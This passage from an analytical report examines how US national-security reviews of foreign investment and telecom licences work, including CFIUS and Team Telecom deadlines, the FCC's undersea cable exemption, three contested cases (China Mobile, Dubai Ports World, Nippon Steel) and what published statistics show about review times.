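The order's sequence suggests that the advisors' 21 days come after the 90-day secondary assessment, though the order does not state this explicitly. The committee ends the assessment by deciding what to recommend, and the Attorney General then notifies the advisors. The FCC also counts the 21 days separately. It expects most reviews to take up to 127 days, the initial review plus NTIA's seven days. For the most complex cases it expects 238 days, which adds the 90-day assessment and the advisors' 21 days, and it accepts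 that a few may take longer. The Justice Department's Q&A, *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, also mentions additional time for cases in which members or advisors disagree.

The 210 days cover the threat assessment, any negotiation over conditions, and the three departments' own discussions and vote. The advisors' objections, the vote that follows them, the notice to the President and the 15-day wait come afterward, though the committee can decide early and complete some of these later steps before day 210.

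The members can open a review of an existing licence by majority vote. These reviews have no 120-day or 90-day limit, and the departments have no deadline until the Attorney General notifies the advisors of a recommendation. The licence holder can respond to the FCC before it revokes or changes the licence.

### Two calendars

The table applies these rules to the company with the Portuguese investor. In the routine case, the Attorney General finds the company's answers complete after 40 days, and the three departments agree on standard conditions. In the contested case, that finding takes 90 days. The three departments then want a denial, perhaps because the investor has a Chinese partner, and the Commerce Department objects. In both calendars, the agencies use all the time they have, and the day of the finding is day 1.

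| Step | Routine case | Contested denial |
|---|---|---|
| FCC refers the application | February 3, 2027 | February 3, 2027 |
| Tailored questions due | March 5 | March 5 |
| Attorney General finds answers complete (day 1) | March 15 | May 4 |
| Threat assessment due | April 14 | June 3 |
| Initial review ends (day 120) | July 12 | August 31 |
| Secondary assessment ends; advisors notified (day 210) | not needed | November 29 |
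| Advisors' deadline to object (day 231) | not needed | December 20 |
| Deadline to resolve objections; members vote (day 240) | not needed | December 29 |
| Deadline to notify the President (day 247) | not needed | January 5, 2028 |
| First day the FCC may learn of the recommendation (day 262) | not needed | January 20 |
| Last day for NTIA to tell the FCC | July 19 (day 127) | January 27 (day 269) |

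The routine case takes 166 days from referral, and the contested one takes 358. The FCC then has to decide on the application.

Commerce's objection accounts for fairly little of the difference. If no advisor had objected, NTIA's last day would have been December 27, so the objection adds at most 31 days, while the wait for complete answers adds 90. Disagreement among the three member departments is harder to measure because it could take up any part of the 210 days.

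### When CFIUS reviews the same deal

If the Portuguese investor were buying the whole company, CFIUS could review the purchase as well. Justice, Defense and Homeland Security would then review the same deal twice, with different powers each time. CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks the deal creates, as Plotinsky points out, but Team Telecom can also address risks that existed before it. Justice might be satisfied with the new owner in the CFIUS review and still want the company to remove Chinese equipment it bought years ago.

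The law firm Hogan Lovells suggested that the FCC stop referring deals that CFIUS had already reviewed. The FCC refused because its referrals also cover law enforcement, foreign policy and trade, while CFIUS looks only at national security. The FCC expected the two reviews to run at the same time in most cases, and thought Team Telecom could finish quickly if CFIUS had reviewed the deal first and no other issues remained. The order helps a little by letting Team Telecom share a company's information with CFIUS.

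However, even if both clocks start on the same day, CFIUS has to finish its investigation by day 90, or day 105 with an extension, while Team Telecom has until day 120. Bressie described a Justice Department practice of refusing to clear a deal in CFIUS until Team Telecom has finished. Under that practice, if Team Telecom used all its time, the companies would have to withdraw and refile their CFIUS notice or leave the President to decide. Refusing clearance would also let Justice hold up a deal that it could not hold up on Team Telecom alone, because it can be outvoted there but not, in practice, in CFIUS.

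It is unclear how common this is now. Bressie described how Justice behaved up to 2020. Three years later, Plotinsky wrote that he and his colleagues generally told clients to expect CFIUS approval first, which would make no sense if Justice always held back. Plotinsky had run the office that would have applied such a policy, so his account probably deserves more weight for the period since the order. Justice may have dropped the practice by then, or may keep it for cases where the two reviews raise the same concern.

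Two T-Mobile deals show different ways of handling the overlap. T-Mobile (2018) announced both committees' approval of its merger with Sprint on the same day, which fits Bressie's account but could also be ordinary coordination. When T-Mobile bought the UScellular assets, CFIUS addressed the security concerns by amending an existing agreement with the company. Team Telecom kept the right to act later, according to a lawyer in Foley & Lardner's *Christopher Swift Assesses CFIUS Involvement in Telecommunications Acquisition*. T-Mobile therefore did not have to negotiate the same conditions twice, but both committees had to trust one set of terms. Broadband Breakfast's *T-Mobile-UScellular Deal Clears Trump Administration Foreign Review* (2025) reported that the deal cleared the foreign ownership review in June 2025.

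### The new rules for undersea cables

The FCC is changing which cases reach the committee, starting with undersea cables. The cable industry had complained of long delays. *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, by the telecoms trade association TIA, claims that licensing had stretched from about nine months to more than three years in some cases. In August 2025, the FCC tightened its security rules for cables and proposed to exempt highly secure applications from Team Telecom review (FCC 2025). It adopted the exemption on June 25, 2026.

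To qualify, an applicant must certify that it meets all ten of the FCC's security standards, which are listed in Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). The applicant must already hold a cable licence that the FCC granted after November 27, 2020 on condition that it comply with a mitigation agreement, and it must have no new owners of 10 percent or more. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, may not own even a small part of the cable, and the cable may not connect to one that lands in an adversary country. The applicant must also report security incidents within 72 hours and accept monitoring after it gets the licence. Team Telecom can object only in "narrow and compelling circumstances", when it has a credible concern about that particular applicant or cable.

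The FCC will also stop referring some licence renewals if Team Telecom reviewed an application from the same company within the previous three years.

In July 2026, the FCC set a start date of September 25 for a few of the new rules and delayed the others, including these changes, indefinitely. According to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date* (2026), companies need not comply with the remaining rules until the White House budget office has reviewed any new paperwork they create. This can take a long time. The FCC (2026) announced the start date for the last of its August 2025 cable rules 11 months after adopting them. Until the FCC sets a date for the exemption, the older referral rules apply.

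Once in force, the exemption will probably have little effect on the caseload at first. In its draft order, the FCC expected only a "select number" of applications to qualify. A newcomer cannot meet the first standard, and the one on adversary ownership will be harder to meet for a cable with many owners. Even without the exemption, the security agencies had recently declined to review six applications that the FCC might ordinarily have referred, according to the draft.

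The cases that remain should be harder on average. The exemption removes repeat applicants with good records, and under the 2025 rules the FCC already presumes that it will refuse applicants controlled by a foreign adversary. Team Telecom would be left mostly with newcomers, companies with complicated ownership and companies with some adversary ties. Its average review could get longer even if it handled every type of case faster than before.

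The exemption also means that the agencies review the same company less often. From 2028, a licence that a company obtained through the exemption in the previous five years can help it qualify for the exemption again. A company could build several cables this way after a single Team Telecom review. The committee might not be able to reopen those licences, because the White House order defines a licence as one that the FCC granted after a referral. Plotinsky, who argued in 2023 for making many Team Telecom reviews voluntary, named undersea cables as an example of where they could stay mandatory.

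## What happened in three contested cases

Two of these cases came shortly before major changes to the rules. Congress rewrote the CFIUS law in 2007, after the agencies took a month to clear a Dubai company's purchase of port terminals. The White House gave Team Telecom deadlines in 2020, a year after the FCC decided an application that China Mobile had filed in 2011. In the third case, Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, the agencies used all the time the newer CFIUS rules allowed and still disagreed.

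### China Mobile USA, 2011 to 2019

China Mobile USA is a Delaware company that the Chinese government ultimately owns. In September 2011, it applied to the FCC for a licence to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. The FCC asked seven agencies whether they had concerns: the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Defense, State and Commerce, the Trade Representative and the White House science office. The first three, known as Team Telecom, reviewed the application for security concerns. They had no deadline, and the FCC's practice was to wait for them to finish.

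The agencies later published a record of their dealings with the company, with most of the substance removed. The dates below come from the exhibits to the Executive Branch recommendation to deny the licence and from the *Reply of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, which defended that recommendation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | China Mobile applies |
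| October 5, 2011 | Team Telecom sends its first questions |
| November 3, 2011 | China Mobile answers |
| February 28, 2012 | Team Telecom sends follow-up questions |
| April 27, 2012 | China Mobile answers |
| October 7, 2013 | China Mobile asks about the status of the review |
| November 21, 2014 | China Mobile offers to discuss conditions |
| May 14, 2015 | The Justice Department lists the factors Team Telecom considers |
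| June 12, 2015 | China Mobile proposes conditions |
| November 16, 2016 | The agencies meet China Mobile to discuss its proposal |
| July 2, 2018 | The agencies recommend a denial |
| May 9, 2019 | The FCC denies the application |

China Mobile's response times explain little of this delay. It answered the two rounds of questions with published dates in 29 and 59 days. The agencies' account lists no message from them to the company between their 2012 questions and a Justice Department letter in May 2015. In that letter, the department listed general factors, such as whether a foreign government could compel the applicant to hand over communications, and said only that some might apply. China Mobile therefore had to propose conditions without knowing which concerns they had to address. It then waited 17 months for a meeting about the proposal, at which the agencies asked whether it would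 accept a narrower licence. The agencies made their recommendation 19 months after that meeting.

Accounts of the cause differ. Kent Bressie, the lawyer whose analysis of the 2020 order appears above, represented China Mobile for much of the review and calls the case the most notorious example of a stalemate among agencies. He dealt with several of those agencies in that role, but it also gave him a reason to blame them. Next TV's *Team Telecom to FCC* reports that an official at NTIA, which delivered the recommendation, blamed bureaucracy and due diligence.

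In June 2020, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report, *Threats to U.S. Networks*, on how the government had overseen Chinese carriers. It faulted Team Telecom for operating informally, with no statutory authority, no fixed timetable and few staff. These weaknesses explain how a difficult case could remain unresolved for years, but they applied to easy cases too, so something about China Mobile must also have mattered. Disagreement among agencies is a plausible explanation, but neither Bressie nor the published correspondence identifies an agency that held out.

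Another likely reason is that the agencies had never done this before. According to the FCC (2019), this was the first time they had recommended denying such a licence on national security and law enforcement grounds. In *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation*, a filing from October 2014, China Mobile International (USA) complained that the FCC had already authorized other Chinese carriers, at least one of them on the basis of assurances to Team Telecom. To refuse China Mobile, the agencies had to explain why similar assurances would not be enough this time, or else accept that the earlier licences might have been a mistake. (The FCC did later revoke the licences of China Telecom and China Unicom.)

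Opponents of the licence also lost fairly little by waiting. In November 2016, China Mobile International (USA) told the FCC that it had not begun to sell international private lines, or mobile service over other carriers' networks, because its application was still pending. The delay therefore gave an agency that wanted a refusal much of what a refusal would achieve, and the company had no deadline to enforce.

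But the company told the FCC in the same filing that it could offer cloud storage, data centers and some private networks without the licence. In an investigation published in August 2026, the House Select Committee on China alleged that China Mobile and two other Chinese carriers still had equipment and other operations in the United States, according to FDD's *New Congressional Investigation Alleges Banned Chinese Firms Never Left Domestic Networks* (2026). If so, the eight-year process left part of the risk in place even though it ended in a denial.

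Why the agencies finally agreed is unclear. NTIA (2018) said only that long discussions with the company had failed to resolve their concerns. The government's view of China had hardened by then. In March 2018, the Trade Representative had published an investigation critical of Chinese technology practices, which NTIA cited in defending the recommendation. If the trade officials had earlier been reluctant to offend Beijing, they had less reason to be by then, but this is a guess.

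China Mobile opposed the recommendation in August 2018, arguing among other things that a denial would break American trade commitments. All five FCC commissioners voted against the company in May 2019.

Some people say the case took seven years and others eight because they measure different periods. The agencies took six years and ten months to make a recommendation, and the FCC then took another ten months, for a total of about seven years and eight months. Skadden's *Executive Order Seeks to Modernize 'Team Telecom' After Years-Long Effort* (2020) counts from the filing to the denial and gets eight years. Bressie's "eight-year review" also includes the FCC's ten months, when the agencies had already finished their part. Seven years is the better measure of how long the agencies took to agree, though even that includes the time they spent on questions and negotiations.

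If one of the three security departments was holding out, the 2020 voting rule would have let the other two end the stalemate.

### Dubai Ports World, 2005 to 2006

In November 2005, Dubai Ports World (DP World), owned by the government of Dubai, announced a bid for P&O, a British company that ran terminals in several American ports. The price was $6.8 billion. CFIUS had 12 members then, and the first stage of its review lasted 30 days.

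The agencies began work well before that stage. According to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS and the Protection of the National Security* (2006), the companies contacted CFIUS on October 17 and briefed the security agencies on October 31. The committee asked for an intelligence assessment of DP World on November 2 and received it about a month later. The companies filed on December 16, and the formal review began the next day. It ended a month later, on January 17, when all 12 members agreed to let the deal go ahead. Three months had passed since the companies first contacted CFIUS.

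The Associated Press reported in February 2006 that the Department of Homeland Security had at first been the only agency to object. Baker (2006), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Stewart Baker*, told senators that the department had never before asked a terminal operator for binding assurances but decided to do so in this case. The companies promised to stay in security programs that were voluntary for everyone else. They also agreed to show the department their American records on written request, without a subpoena or a warrant. The department made its consent conditional on these promises, and the letter containing them was final on January 6, three weeks into the review.

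The agencies did disagree, but they settled the dispute through mitigation before the deadline. Homeland Security then had no remaining objection, so nobody asked for the 45-day investigation. Administration officials told Congress that this second stage was necessary only if a member agency saw a security threat, according to Government Executive's *Administration officials say port takeover underwent rigorous review* (2006).

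A 1992 amendment required an investigation when a foreign government's company bought a business and the purchase could affect national security. Critics argued that the DP World deal met this test because the company was state-owned and ports mattered to security (Capital News Service, 2006). The administration held that the requirement did not apply if the agencies had found no threat. Under that reading, an agreement among the agencies could remove a safeguard that Congress had meant to be mandatory.

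The reaction began in February. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee urged the White House to reconsider, according to Marine Link's *White House Urged to Review Port Deal* (2006). Members of both parties were angry that nobody had told them about the deal. President Bush defended the clearance and threatened to veto any law that blocked it. The White House (2006) emphasized in a fact sheet that 12 agencies and the government's counterterrorism experts had reviewed the deal. But it also said that Bush had learned of the deal only after the clearance.

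On February 26, Senator John Warner announced that DP World had accepted another 45-day investigation, which calmed the dispute for a time, according to the security nonprofit NTI. But on March 8, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. The next day, 51 days after the clearance, DP World said it would transfer the American terminals to a US owner.

The best evidence that the agencies agreed too quickly is a memo the Coast Guard's intelligence staff wrote before the clearance, which said that gaps in their information prevented a full assessment of the threat. FreightWaves' *DHS officials defend review of Dubai port operator* reports that the Coast Guard signed off after these initial doubts, and that senators wanted to know how it had resolved them. Opponents thought the memo should have triggered the longer investigation. An extra 45 days might have filled some of the gaps. The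 assurances could not fill them, but did give Homeland Security a way to collect information later, including the names of DP World's employees in the United States.

In September 2005, before the ports dispute, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that CFIUS's reluctance to open investigations left agencies less time to analyze security concerns. The reluctance came partly from fear of discouraging foreign investors. Media Matters' *AP failed to note that Dubai Ports World is foreign-owned* quotes the passage. Media Matters is an advocacy group, but the GAO made the criticism independently.

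Officials had a fairly strong defense. Baker pointed out that DP World would take over 24 terminals, fewer than 5 percent of the regulated facilities in the six ports involved. Terminal operators unload and store containers, while the Coast Guard and customs officers are responsible for security and apply the same rules to operators of every nationality. DP World had also helped the United States screen cargo in Dubai. In CFIUS's terms, officials were arguing that the vulnerability was small enough to make even an incomplete picture of the threat tolerable.

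The Department of Defense (2006) called its own review comprehensive. Seventeen of its organizations, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and National Security Agency, reviewed the filing between December 21 and January 6, and none wanted an investigation. The number of organizations makes the review sound more thorough than it was. The short review period included Christmas and New Year, and no one above a deputy under secretary approved any of the organizations' positions. Each organization was also looking for different problems. The Army, for instance, wanted to know whether it could still rely on the ports for shipping, so its "no objection" did not address the Coast Guard's question about terrorism.

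The agencies examined the deal more carefully than a one-month clearance suggests, and the assurances show that they could find a problem and act on it. The review's weaknesses were that the intelligence remained incomplete and no senior official had to take responsibility for accepting this. Nobody can say whether a longer investigation would have changed the outcome, because DP World gave up the terminals before the second review reached a conclusion. Much of the public objection was to an Arab state owning port terminals at all, and another 45 days of analysis would probably not have answered it.

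Congress addressed several of these complaints in the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007. The act introduced the default investigation of purchases by foreign governments and the certifications to Congress that CFIUS still uses. It also included a clear duty to consider critical infrastructure, which one senator had requested, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. For a case like DP World's, the act added time and required more senior people to sign, but it did not add agencies to the decision.

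### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, 2023 to 2025

On December 18, 2023, Japan's largest steelmaker, Nippon Steel, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state in the 2024 election. In March 2024, months before the agencies finished their review, President Biden said the company should remain American-owned. Donald Trump, then a candidate, had already promised to block the deal.

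At the end of August, CFIUS told the companies its concerns. According to press reports, the committee thought Nippon might cut steel production in the United States, which could leave transport and construction projects short of steel. It also thought Nippon might discourage U.S. Steel from asking for tariffs on foreign competitors.

Officials at the Defense, State and Treasury Departments reportedly saw little security risk, or thought that conditions could deal with it. The strongest opposition came from the Trade Representative, an economic official. The committee's concern about tariffs, which are part of the Trade Representative's job, helps explain this. The reported split was therefore not the usual one between security and economic departments, which shows that an agency's usual role in CFIUS is not a reliable guide to its position in a particular case.

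The committee's deadline was in September 2024. It let the companies withdraw and refile their notice, which gave the agencies another 90 days and moved the decision past the November election. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies needed that time to settle their differences or the White House preferred to wait.

Even with the extra time, the agencies could not agree on whether Nippon's promises, which included putting American citizens in most of the top positions at U.S. Steel, would be enough. On December 23, the last day, the committee sent the case to President Biden without a consensus recommendation, as the rules require when the agencies deadlock. Biden had 15 days to decide. He prohibited the deal 11 days later, on January 3, 2025, stating that there was credible evidence that Nippon might act in a way that threatened national security.

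The companies sued, arguing that Biden had decided for political reasons long before the committee finished and that its review had been a sham. The committee extended the companies' deadline for abandoning the deal to June 18. On April 7, President Trump ordered CFIUS to review the purchase again from the beginning and report within 45 days. He asked whether the companies' proposed measures would be enough, and told the committee to describe each agency's position and reasons.

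The committee reported in May. Most members now reportedly believed that conditions could address the risk. On June 13, President Trump changed Biden's order to allow the purchase if the companies signed a national security agreement. They signed, and the deal closed on June 18, 18 months after its announcement.

The agreement requires Nippon to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. The government also received a "golden share", which lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or sending production abroad.

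The disagreement about security can be partly separated from the political direction. The agencies faced a real question about whether a foreign owner with mills elsewhere would keep American ones running, and whether the government could enforce a promise to do so. Reasonable officials could differ. The question had little to do with espionage or Japan's intentions toward the United States, but the law does not limit national security to those concerns.

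The order of events shows the political direction. Biden announced his opposition to the sale nine months before the committee finished, so an agency head who favored approval would have had to contradict the President in public, or at least on paper. Trump also opposed the sale as a candidate, but he spoke favorably of a Japanese "investment" before the second review ended. By then his own appointees ran the departments, so their greater willingness to accept conditions is weak evidence that the officials in the first review had misjudged the risk.

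The terms improved between the two decisions, which makes the reversal look less arbitrary, but they improved less than it seems. Days before Biden's decision, Nippon had reportedly offered the government a veto over cuts in U.S. Steel's production capacity, which would have addressed the main security concern in much the same way as the golden share. The larger investment and the protection for the Pittsburgh headquarters mattered more to workers and politicians than to the supply of steel. The case reached the President because the agencies disagreed, but politics probably explains more of what the two presidents decided.

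### How the deadlines mattered

| | China Mobile USA | Dubai Ports World | Nippon Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | none | 30 days, plus 45 if the agencies investigated | 90 days, which refiling restarted |
| Agreement among agencies | after almost seven years | before the first deadline | none by December 2024 |
| How the case ended | the FCC denied the licence | the buyer gave up the terminals under pressure from Congress | one president blocked the deal and the next allowed it |
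| Total time | seven years and eight months | about three months to clearance, then 51 days | 18 months |

The China Mobile review had no deadline, so the agencies could leave it undecided for years without having to explain the delay to anyone more senior. The Dubai review had a deadline, but the agencies agreed early, and the case never reached the people who would later have to defend the clearance. The Nippon review had both a deadline and a duty to escalate, so after one restart the agencies had to refer their disagreement to a president who had already taken a side.

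## How long the reviews take, and why

CFIUS publishes its average review times every year, and they are almost as long as the law allows. Team Telecom does not publish its averages. Neither committee discloses when each agency agreed to an outcome, so any estimate of how long agreement takes must rely on indirect evidence.

### CFIUS's official averages

CFIUS released its figures for 2025 in August 2026. The table compares them with CFIUS's figures for 2024.

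| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 325 | 347 |
| Short declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 116 | 114 |
| Average days for a declaration (median) | 30.1 (30) | 30.1 (30) |
| Average days for a notice closed in review (median) | 46.5 (46) | 45.4 (45) |
| Average days for a notice closed in investigation (median) | 87.5 (91) | 82.8 (91) |
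| 15-day extensions | 2 | 8 |

The investigation figures count from day 1 of the review. An investigation lasts at most 45 days, or 60 with an extension, so it could not average 82.8 days. The investigation alone took roughly 38 days on average in 2025 and 42 in 2024.

In the introduction to the 2025 report, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, wrote that CFIUS had cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first stage, which lasts up to 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice. The share of all 347 filings is at most 52 percent, because CFIUS cleared 92 declarations and no more than 90 notices without an investigation. Pilkerton was probably counting deals rather than filings. Companies refiled 37 notices within the year, and CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 declarations. Excluding those 73 duplicates raises the maximum to 66 percent.

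### Why the averages are so close to the limit

Nearly all reviews finish at the 45-day deadline. They average 45.4 days, and a review can run past day 45 only when that day falls on a weekend or holiday. If the amount of work decided how long a review took, some simple cases would finish in 20 days and harder ones in 40. Nearly all declarations also finish at their deadline, which is shorter.

This suggests agencies take as long as they are allowed. Officials with several open cases naturally work first on the one due soonest, and nobody gains much by finishing early. An agency that signs off on day 20 also gives up the chance to raise a concern on day 40.

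Investigations vary more in length. The median was 91 days, so about half ran to the limit. The average was only 82.8 days, so the quicker half must have averaged about 75 days or less, compared with 84 by the same calculation for 2024. The quicker cases therefore got quicker in 2025, while the typical investigation still used all its time. CFIUS does not say whether it counts notices that companies withdrew as closed. If it does, many of the 91-day cases were deals that ran out of time without clearance.

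An earlier rule change also suggests that deadlines matter. The 2018 law lengthened the first stage from 30 days to 45. The share of notices that CFIUS investigated fell from 69 percent in 2018 to 49 percent in 2019, although the number of notices hardly changed (229 and 231) and the same agencies had to agree. Many of the earlier investigations probably began because the agencies needed a few more days, not because one of them objected. Chinese investment in the United States was falling at the time, which may explain part of the drop.

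### What the averages leave out

The official count of review days starts only after the Treasury accepts a notice. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and 3.44 to accept a formal one, or about 12 calendar days altogether. No published figure covers the time companies spend writing and revising the draft.

The count also restarts when companies withdraw and refile a notice, as they did with 51 of the 2025 notices. Plotinsky mentions a Chinese company's purchase of F-star Therapeutics, which CFIUS cleared in March 2023 after two refilings.

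The averages also exclude days when a funding lapse tolled the deadlines. CFIUS reports more than 120 such days, and the dates it gives for three lapses add up to 123:

- October 1 to November 12, 2025, when the whole government lost funding (43 days)
- January 31 to February 3, 2026, when the Treasury and several other member agencies did (4 days)
- February 14 to April 30, 2026, when parts of Homeland Security did (76 days)

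Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* places all 123 lapse days in the reporting period, but only the first 43 fell in 2025. The 2026 lapses matter for the 2025 averages because they affected notices filed late in the year. Few deals can have lost all 123 days, since they would have had to be before the committee from September to mid-February.

The third funding lapse stopped the clock on every case, even though eight of the nine agencies still had money. Having many agencies on a committee can cause this kind of delay even when they agree. The funded agencies could presumably keep working, and those days did not add to the official count. Part of the fall in the average investigation time, from 87.5 days to 82.8, may therefore reflect work the agencies did while the clock was stopped.

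A review that officially takes 83 days can last five months in practice. In an invented example, the companies submit a draft notice on July 21, 2025, CFIUS responds at about its average speed, and the companies take two weeks to revise the draft.

| Period | What happens | Days | In the official figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 to 27 | CFIUS reads the draft | 7 | no |
| July 28 to August 10 | the companies revise it | 14 | no |
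| August 11 to 14 | CFIUS checks and accepts the formal notice | 4 | no |
| August 15 to September 30 | review, and the start of the investigation | 47 | yes |
| October 1 to November 12 | the government has no funding | 43 | no |
| November 13 to December 18 | rest of the investigation | 36 | yes |

The companies wait 151 days, but the annual report shows 83. Without the lapse, they would have waited 108. If they had instead refiled on December 18, and CFIUS had accepted the new notice that day and cleared it on its 45th day, they would have waited 200 days, including the short lapse in early 2026. The statistics would then show two notices, neither over 90 days.

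### What little is known about Team Telecom's times

The evidence on how long Team Telecom reviews take is limited to a few estimates by practitioners, one small FCC sample and the dates of individual cases. The Justice Department's *Team Telecom* page describes the committee's options and members but gives no durations.

The only average for the years before 2020 comes from a practitioner interviewed in Financier Worldwide's *Team Telecom review and national security*, who said that the committee's review added 250 days to the FCC's process. The origin of that figure is unclear. It roughly fits Next TV's *FCC Wants Shot Clock on Team Telecom Reviews*, which reported that people at the FCC hoped a deadline would cut reviews from as much as a year to three months. China Mobile waited almost seven years, which was far from typical.

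The best estimate for reviews since 2020 comes from Plotinsky, who said in 2023 that a nominal 120-day review takes six to eight months. If his estimate and the 250-day average are both about right, the 2020 order shortened an ordinary review by 10 to 70 days. The order probably did more to prevent extreme cases than to speed up normal ones. But the two figures come from different people and may not measure the same period.

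According to the National Law Review, before the FCC introduced its standard questions, companies often waited several weeks or even months for the referral and the committee's first questions. That wait has probably shortened, but the only recent figure is the FCC's 22-day average for six cable applications.

A few recent cases have public dates:

- T-Mobile's purchase of UScellular assets took about six months to clear, from December 2024 to June 2025.
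- The Justice Department told the FCC on August 7, 2026 that a review of T-Mobile's fiber venture with Oak Hill Capital had begun, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile's $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026). If the 120 days started that day, they ended on December 4.
- The 120-day review of the Verizon-BT venture began in December 2026, six months after the companies agreed to it. Part of that time went on preparing the applications.

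These are large deals that attracted reporters, so they may not be typical.

The Justice Department reports in its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* that Team Telecom concluded 102 percent more cases in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, than in the year before. The 2025 total was only 7 percent above the average for the previous five years, so Team Telecom must have concluded roughly half the usual number in fiscal 2024. The department also says that simpler procedures have shortened its reviews, but it gives no figure. Many of the cases it closed in 2025 were old, so the average age of a finished case may even have risen that year.

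Reviews of existing licences, which have no 120-day limit, seem to take much longer. The Justice Department (2024) reported that Team Telecom opened ten in fiscal 2023 and that all ten were still open. In fiscal 2025, it opened one more and was still considering 11 others, though some of those 11 may have been opened after fiscal 2023.

### Company answers and intelligence work

In CFIUS, companies normally have three business days to answer a question, so slow answers should not add much time to the review of a single filing. They matter more in a hard case with many rounds of questions. CFIUS lists needing more time to answer as one reason companies withdraw and refile.

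Plotinsky's estimate implies that Team Telecom waits two to four months for complete answers, though the agencies cause part of that delay themselves.

The intelligence agencies have 30 days to write a threat assessment for either committee. That is two thirds of a CFIUS review and a quarter of Team Telecom's initial review. The other agencies can study the American business in the meantime, so an assessment delivered on time should add less than 30 days to the review. Nobody publishes how often the assessments arrive late.

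### Negotiating conditions

Negotiation over mitigation is the best-documented cause of long CFIUS cases. According to CFIUS, most withdrawals in both 2023 and 2024 came after the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*, by the law firm White & Case, similarly links refilings to mitigation cases that did not finish in one cycle. It reports that withdrawals and refilings rose from 19 percent of notices in 2023 to 23 percent in 2024. CFIUS's own figures show withdrawals during investigations falling slightly, from 24 percent to 23 percent, so the firm may have compared two different measures.

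Conditions also help explain why Team Telecom takes longer than CFIUS. About 58 percent of Team Telecom referrals required mitigation in fiscal 2025, compared with 12 percent of CFIUS notices in calendar 2025. Team Telecom's share may be falling over the longer term, since it recommended conditions for 70 percent of the applications it completed in fiscal 2022. The Justice Department, however, presents the 58 percent as a sign that cases are becoming more complex.

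Much of this work happens in the first negotiation, as the undersea cable cases show. In fiscal 2025, Team Telecom closed 20 cases involving new cables without any secondary assessment. The Justice Department credits the complex talks held in fiscal 2024 with companies such as Google and Meta. Once the agencies and a company have agreed on terms for one cable, they can presumably reuse most of them for the next.

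Disagreement among agencies can still account for some of the time spent on conditions. If Defense and Commerce argue for three weeks over what to demand from a company, and the company then needs more time to consider those demands, CFIUS would cite only the company's need for time when explaining the withdrawal.

### Staff and caseload

GAO's *Foreign Investment and National Security* (2018) found that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed rose by 55 percent from 2011 to 2016, while the number of staff assigned to them rose by only 11 percent, from 82 to 91. The yearly workload grew from 1.4 to 1.9 deals per staff member. The Treasury had not coordinated the agencies' efforts to work out how many people they needed. An official also told GAO that deals involving new technologies such as AI and robotics typically needed extra time.

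The Defense Department's staffing also had not kept pace with its caseload, according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Should Boost CFIUS Foreign Investment Reviews, GAO Says* (2018). The department helped lead 99 cases in 2017, about 57 percent more than in 2012. GAO also found inconsistencies in how it reviewed deals that involved new technologies or sites near important military locations. A staff shortage in one department can delay a whole case, because the others have to wait for its position even after they finish their own work.

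Before 2020, Team Telecom was also short of people. Steptoe's *The Long Pending Team Telecom Reform May Have Begun* (2016) blamed many delays on inadequate resources and the lack of real deadlines. Law firms like Steptoe see the delay but not how the agencies divide their work.

GAO's later findings are less about speed. In 2024, GAO reported that staffing affected how well agencies monitored companies' compliance with conditions. Officials at three of the five agencies it examined considered their resources inadequate, according to WTTL's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*. Monitoring mostly happens after a clearance, but it could still affect a review if an agency that cannot monitor a condition holds out for a different one.

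More recent figures suggest that caseload is not the main cause of long CFIUS reviews. The committee received 28 percent fewer notices in 2025 than in 2022 (207, down from 286). But the share that went to investigation fell only from 57 percent to 55, and the share withdrawn during an investigation fell only from 30 percent to 28. If the agencies had mainly been short of time, both shares should have fallen further, unless the cases also became harder.

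The Justice Department's experience is also hard to interpret. Its foreign investment office last received a permanent staff increase in fiscal 2020, and its workload has grown every year since. Yet Team Telecom finished twice as many cases in fiscal 2025 as in 2024. Perhaps the streamlining worked, or perhaps many of the old cases needed only a decision that someone had put off.

### How much of the delay comes from needing agreement

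No published data separate the time agencies spend reaching agreement from the rest of the review, so the share of the delay caused by consensus is unknown. The CFIUS averages do give a rough upper limit for a single filing. In 2025, notices closed in investigation took 37 days longer on average than those closed in review. If a member's objection had caused every investigation, disagreement would have added about 37 days to each, or 21 days to the average notice. The real figure must be lower, because purchases by foreign governments go to investigation by default and companies need time to consider conditions. Refilings would raise the limit, because a second notice can add another 90 days.

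This calculation assumes that requiring agreement adds no time in the first 45 days. That is probably close to the truth for easy cases, which use the whole period anyway. If Congress let the Treasury decide alone but kept the 45-day deadline, these reviews might not get any shorter. A shorter deadline might shorten them, but CFIUS cleared 92 declarations in about 30 days each in 2025 under its existing rules on agreement, so nine agencies can evidently agree on a simple deal quickly.

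The lead agency seems to affect how long a review takes. Forty-five percent of the declarations that Justice helped lead in fiscal 2025 ended in a full filing, compared with 26 percent of those led by other agencies. A full filing adds at least several weeks. Justice may be more cautious, or the Treasury may give it harder cases.

The 2020 order that reformed Team Telecom both allowed members to outvote each other and introduced the deadlines, so even accurate average review times from before and after would not show which change had the greater effect.

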